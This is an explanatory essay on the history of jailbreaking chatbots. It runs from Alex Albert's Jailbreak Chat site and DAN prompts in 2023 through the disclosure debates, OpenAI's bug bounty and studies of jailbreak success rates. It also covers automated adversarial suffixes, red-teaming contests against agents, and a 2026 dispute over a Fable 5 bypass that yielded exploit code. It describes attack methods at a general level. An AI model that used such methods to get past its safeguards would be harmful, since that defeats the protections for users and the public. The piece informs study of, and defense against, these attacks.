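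Publicity was still a fair reason to post jailbreaks. Many people who read about them in March and April 2023 would never have read OpenAI's system card, and they at least learned that the guardrails could fail. Albert suggested to some OpenAI employees that the company use jailbreaks to teach the public, by showing a bad answer and explaining why the model gave it. That would have addressed much of the objection, but it depended on OpenAI, and jailbreaks posted on Twitter usually came without such an explanation.

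### Why not tell OpenAI first?

Some people asked Albert why he did not report his jailbreaks to OpenAI before publishing them. He replied in the 23 March newsletter that the company already knew about many of the weaknesses, and that Kumar had tried to contact it weeks earlier. He also considered a jailbreak much less serious than a flaw that exposes users' private data, which he said people should report confidentially "100%" of the time.

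Frase disagreed. She told Freethink that jailbreakers should report a flaw to the company first, give it a chance to fix the problem, and go public only if it did nothing. Publishing immediately, she said, could raise the risk that bad actors would use the flaw before the company had dealt with it. Freethink had defended jailbreakers by comparing them to "white hat" hackers, who break into systems to make them safer. White hats follow the practice Frase described, but Albert had not.

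According to Freethink, Albert said he and Kumar had shared their jailbreaks with OpenAI first and posted them only after weeks without a response. This fits Kumar's account of his own emails, but it seems to conflict with what Albert wrote in March, when he explained why he did not share his jailbreaks with the company. He also could not have waited weeks before posting the 16 March jailbreak, because GPT-4 had come out only two days earlier. The statement is most likely true of Kumar's original technique but not of the GPT-4 prompts that made Albert known.

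It is less clear how much private disclosure would have achieved. A company can patch an ordinary software bug before the public hears of it, but it cannot eliminate jailbreaks in the same way. Later in 2023, a team from Carnegie Mellon University told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about a set of attacks before publishing them. According to Fast Company, this gave the companies time to block those exact attacks but not "to block adversarial attacks more generally", and the team had thousands more.

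That supports Albert's view that a jailbreak differs from a data leak. It also supports more caution, because a prompt that the company can't quickly block keeps working after it is published. When Albert spoke to The Cognitive Revolution, GPT-4 had been out for four weeks, and neither he nor Labenz knew of any update to it. Albert could easily have emailed OpenAI a week or two before each post, and the Carnegie Mellon team showed that it was possible to give a warning and still publish. Still, Kumar's unanswered emails gave Albert some reason to doubt that anyone would read his.

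Albert told Labenz that he was in the "sunlight's the best disinfectant" camp for now. He added that GPT-5 could be a "whole different ballgame" and that he would probably have to use more discretion.

### A bounty without jailbreaks

OpenAI's first public response to Albert was friendly. On 16 March, Brockman shared one of Albert's posts and praised "democratized red teaming". He added that he expected the stakes to rise a lot over time and that OpenAI was considering "a bounty program/network of red-teamers". Freethink took this as a sign that he agreed with Albert about amateur testing.

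Judging by the times printed in Albert's newsletter, Brockman wrote almost four hours before Albert announced his GPT-4 jailbreak, so he was more likely responding to a Twitter thread reporting that most of the old prompts failed on the new model. Albert had mentioned the thread that day in *GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks*. If so, Brockman was praising amateur red teaming when its results made OpenAI look good.

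On 11 April, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty that would pay between $200 and $20,000 per flaw, depending on severity. The rules, which BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* quoted at length, excluded jailbreaks and mentioned DAN by name. They also excluded getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do them or write malicious code. OpenAI said, in a passage TechTarget also quoted, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to submit them through a separate form, without payment, so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

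Metz cited Brockman's post as evidence that OpenAI was paying attention, which was reasonable on 8 April. The Taipei Times (2023) printed the same passage on 13 April, two days after OpenAI launched a bounty that excluded jailbreaks.

Albert heard the news on the morning of his podcast interview, which The Cognitive Revolution released on 20 April, also under the title *Why Jailbreaking ChatGPT Is A Public Good* (2023). He asked whether OpenAI's talk about jailbreaks was "all just lip service", and used the same phrase in his newsletter that week. He offered three guesses at the company's motives in the newsletter: it was getting the work for free, it did not think jailbreaks mattered much, and there were too many variations to reward them all.

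He had a good answer to the last of these. The variations shared a limited number of tactics, so OpenAI could pay for new tactics instead of new wordings. He proposed rewarding people whose jailbreaks were added to the set of requests used to test GPT-5. His supporting argument, that OpenAI could not have measured an 82% drop in forbidden answers if the number of possible jailbreaks were infinite, was poor, because a company can test a sample however many there are.

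The charge of lip service was partly fair. OpenAI wanted jailbreak reports but would not pay for them, while offering up to $20,000 for other flaws. But Brockman had only said that the company was considering a program. OpenAI's stated reason for excluding jailbreaks was also real, as the Carnegie Mellon case later showed. The exclusion did not prove that OpenAI considered jailbreaks unimportant. Albert drew that conclusion on the podcast and used it to support his view that publishing jailbreaks did little harm.

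Albert wrote in his newsletter that he hoped for a program that paid for jailbreaks but would bet against it happening. He was at least partly wrong, since OpenAI later ran private bounties for certain kinds of harm, though its public safety bounty still excluded jailbreaks.

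## From the site's last updates to the disputes of 2026

Jailbreak Chat stopped growing about a month after the Bloomberg profile. On 20 April 2023 Albert announced in his newsletter that he had made the site's code public, and he sent the last regular issue on 11 May. Shen and colleagues found no updates to the site after May.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreaks changed during 2023, gives a later end date, saying the site was maintained from early 2023 to 2024. Both accounts can be right if the site stayed online and took votes after new prompts stopped arriving. The study tracked the votes through 188 copies of the site that the Internet Archive saved between February and late December 2023. By April 2025 nobody was maintaining the site. The archived copies survive, but it is unclear whether the original address still works.

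In *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, Albert (2023) announced on 30 June that he had joined Anthropic as a "resident prompt engineer", someone who works out how best to word instructions for a model. He did not mention Jailbreak Chat, but in the previous two months he had graduated, decided to change careers and moved twice, which probably explains why the site went quiet.

He went to work for an AI company after spending the spring criticizing such companies for deciding their models' values in private. He later led Claude Relations at Anthropic, according to a biography on the website of AI Engineer, a conference for software developers. The biography describes Jailbreak Chat, which he called a fun side project in 2023, as an early sign of his interest in "adversarial model testing".

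### What researchers did with the prompts

Researchers in Singapore, Australia, the United States and China had already tested 78 of the site's prompts for *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They wrote 40 questions on eight subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each question five times with every prompt. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21, and the researchers judged the answers by hand.

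GPT-3.5 gave a forbidden answer in 87.2% of attempts and GPT-4 in 74.6%. One sentence in the study attributes the 87.2% rate to GPT-4, but the study's counts show that it belongs to GPT-3.5.

Even the correct rates overstate the effect of the prompts, because GPT-4 answered every question on two of the subjects, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, without any jailbreak. Leaving those two out lowers the rates to 82.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for GPT-4. The prompts still made a large difference. When the researchers asked the remaining questions without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer in only 8 of 150 attempts.

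These results differ sharply from Albert's count in March, when only 7 of about 70 prompts met his standard on GPT-4. GPT-4's failure rate in the study implies that at least 52 of the 78 prompts worked at least once. Much of the gap arises because Albert was looking for dangerous answers, whereas the study counted any answer that broke the rules, even if the question was fairly tame, such as how to monitor employees with facial recognition.

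Tame questions can't explain the whole difference. The prompts worked least often against GPT-4 on harmful content, a category that included a question about bullying someone into self-harm, but even there they succeeded 45% of the time. The researchers had also picked out the prompts they considered genuine jailbreaks and collected them until late April, by which time Albert had added some written for GPT-4. His test is still a fair guide to what a visitor would have found in mid-March, but the study is better evidence of what a patient visitor could do six weeks later.

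It also reports a drop in forbidden answers of only about 20% with jailbreaks added and the two unrestricted subjects excluded, compared with the 82% drop OpenAI had announced.

Version 5.0 of DAN, the first to draw press coverage, succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts. Excluding the 50 attempts on the two unrestricted subjects, it succeeded in 43 of 150. Version 9.0, from early March, succeeded every time. The researchers thought OpenAI had learned to block the older wording, so the result can't show how well version 5.0 had worked when CNBC wrote about it in February.

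Jailbreak Chat's 79 prompts made up only 5.6% of the 1,405 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues gathered from December 2022 to December 2023. Until August most of the others came from Reddit and Discord, and from September more than three-quarters came from websites such as FlowGPT. The share somewhat understates the site's importance, because the site had stopped updating in May and a count of prompts does not measure how many people used them. Piet and colleagues re-examined the collection and removed 1,036 FlowGPT entries as role-plays written for a single purpose. Jailbreak Chat's share of the remaining general-purpose jailbreaks was closer to 8%.

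Albert's figure of a thousand amateurs was close. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, but 632 of them shared only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

OpenAI responded by updating ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, after which about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. This result supports OpenAI's stated reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty.

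### From pastime to paid work

In July 2023 The New York Times covered jailbreaking as a scientific problem. Cade Metz (2023), a different reporter from Bloomberg's Rachel Metz, wrote about a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety that had automated it. The team used open-source models, whose workings anyone can examine, to compute strings of characters that could be added to a forbidden request to keep a chatbot from refusing it. The strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, which surprised the researchers.

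The spring coverage had been entirely about people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, but Cade Metz's article gave them one sentence. Metz quoted professors and all three companies. OpenAI, which had not answered Vice in March, said it appreciated that the researchers had disclosed their attacks. They had disclosed them only a few days before publication, and they withheld some of the strings, though the newspaper printed one.

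Automation weakened the case for relying on a thousand amateurs. "You can create as many of these attacks as you want," said Zico Kolter, one of the researchers. But it did not make amateurs obsolete. Piet and colleagues left computed attacks out of their data because they were less common in practice, cost more and required expertise.

By February 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing the people who broke into AI models as ethical hackers. It connected their work to recent political changes. The head of the US AI Safety Institute had left, and Vice President JD Vance had promised at a summit in Paris to protect American AI from theft and misuse. Fortune suggested that keeping intruders out of models might seem more urgent than preventing an all-powerful AI from going out of control. Albert had hoped jailbreaks would lead readers to larger questions about AI, but this article treated the break-ins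 themselves as the issue.

The next month, jailbreakers competed for money in a contest hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models between 8 March and 6 April, with $171,800 in prizes. The Decoder counted nearly 2,000 participants and reported that they got every system to break its own rules. The targets were AI agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and the successes included unauthorized access to data and illegal financial transactions.

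About 3.4% of the attempts in the contest succeeded. That rate isn't comparable to the much higher ones for Jailbreak Chat's prompts two years earlier, because the contest counted every failed experiment, while the 2023 study started with finished prompts.

*Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, an article by Aaron Holmes in The Information, opens with Dan Lahav's schoolboy obsession with Isaac Asimov's robot stories, much as a profile of a hobbyist might, though its headline is about money.

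### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Fable's guardrails were supposed to keep those abilities from the public. Researchers at Amazon got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon and at least five other companies called officials on 11 and 12 June. By the evening of 12 June, the government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

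Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the order was far out of proportion. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her account that Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had agreed to repair it, and that the researchers had turned the repairs into tests by hand. She considered this ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison posted, that Anthropic was not paying her. Anthropic's own tests supported her view. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models that could produce the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

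Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the flaw. David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported Sacks's argument that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious. An Axios source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic had the better argument about this bypass, because withdrawing Fable did not remove an ability that other public models already offered. The complaint about its conduct is harder to judge. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details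 of the threat, whereas Sacks said the company knew of the flaw and would not act.

### Grading a jailbreak

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". By Anthropic's count, the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders but too pessimistic about the fix.

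While Fable was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The paper recommends that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and grade them on four scales. DAN and Amazon's bypass would get very different grades, and the government would match its response to the grade, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

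| Scale | What it measures | DAN on ChatGPT | Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | How many kinds of forbidden request it works for | Almost any subject | One kind of coding task, according to Anthropic |
| Depth | Whether it works for one reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task | Replies in a conversation | Code repairs, followed by manual work |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the answers are, and whether people could get them elsewhere | Mostly offensive or invented text | Disputed |
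| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Anyone who could copy text | A few companies at first, then anyone who read the news |

CNAS uses DAN as its example of a universal jailbreak, meaning that the same added text works for many different forbidden requests. Counting the scales on which a jailbreak scores high would rank DAN above a narrow technique that helped a few experts attack a power grid, so the "unlocks" scale has to be weighted most heavily. It is also the scale on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

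The last row shows that press coverage can raise a jailbreak's grade. Kahn's headline in Fortune contained the wording that had worked on Fable. Publishing it probably did little harm, because the model was offline by then and came back with the new filter. A reporter covering a jailbreak of a model that is still online would have to consider whether publishing the wording could do harm.

Anthropic put forward a similar scheme on 30 June and said it was drafting a shared version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic's scheme would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion would have favored Anthropic in the Fable dispute. Anthropic would use the scores to decide how quickly to respond, whereas CNAS wants government agencies to do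 the grading. CNAS's proposal would have required officials to test the bypass on other models, though neither scheme would have forced Anthropic and the White House to agree in June.

### Albert's expectations, three years on

Albert predicted in March 2023 that people would find new jailbreaks for GPT-4, though doing so would take more thought. By January 2026, according to CNAS, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defense without finding a universal jailbreak. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

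Whether jailbreaking now takes more thought depends on the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. Amazon's rewording showed that a narrow bypass can still take as little effort as the role-play Albert wrote in under ten minutes.

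He also expected the stakes to rise as models became more capable, and they have. GPT-4 had given him poor hacking instructions, whereas Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK institute tests hacking ability, Kahn reported. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking ability would be far more dangerous than anything on Albert's site. Amazon's jailbreak did not do that, and neither Sacks nor the officials who spoke to Axios described any attack carried out with it. So far the dispute is stronger evidence of growing government concern about jailbreaks than of growing damage from them.

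Albert's third expectation, that OpenAI would probably never pay for jailbreaks, proved wrong when the company offered private bounties. OpenAI also supported Gray Swan's contest, as did Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The contest's prizes averaged less than $100 per participant, so most amateurs were still working for very little. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It did not mention payment, but it promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels day and night. With that monitoring, Kumar would at least have got an answer sooner than he did from OpenAI in 2023. But OpenAI's public bounty would still not have paid for the all-purpose prompts that filled Jailbreak Chat.
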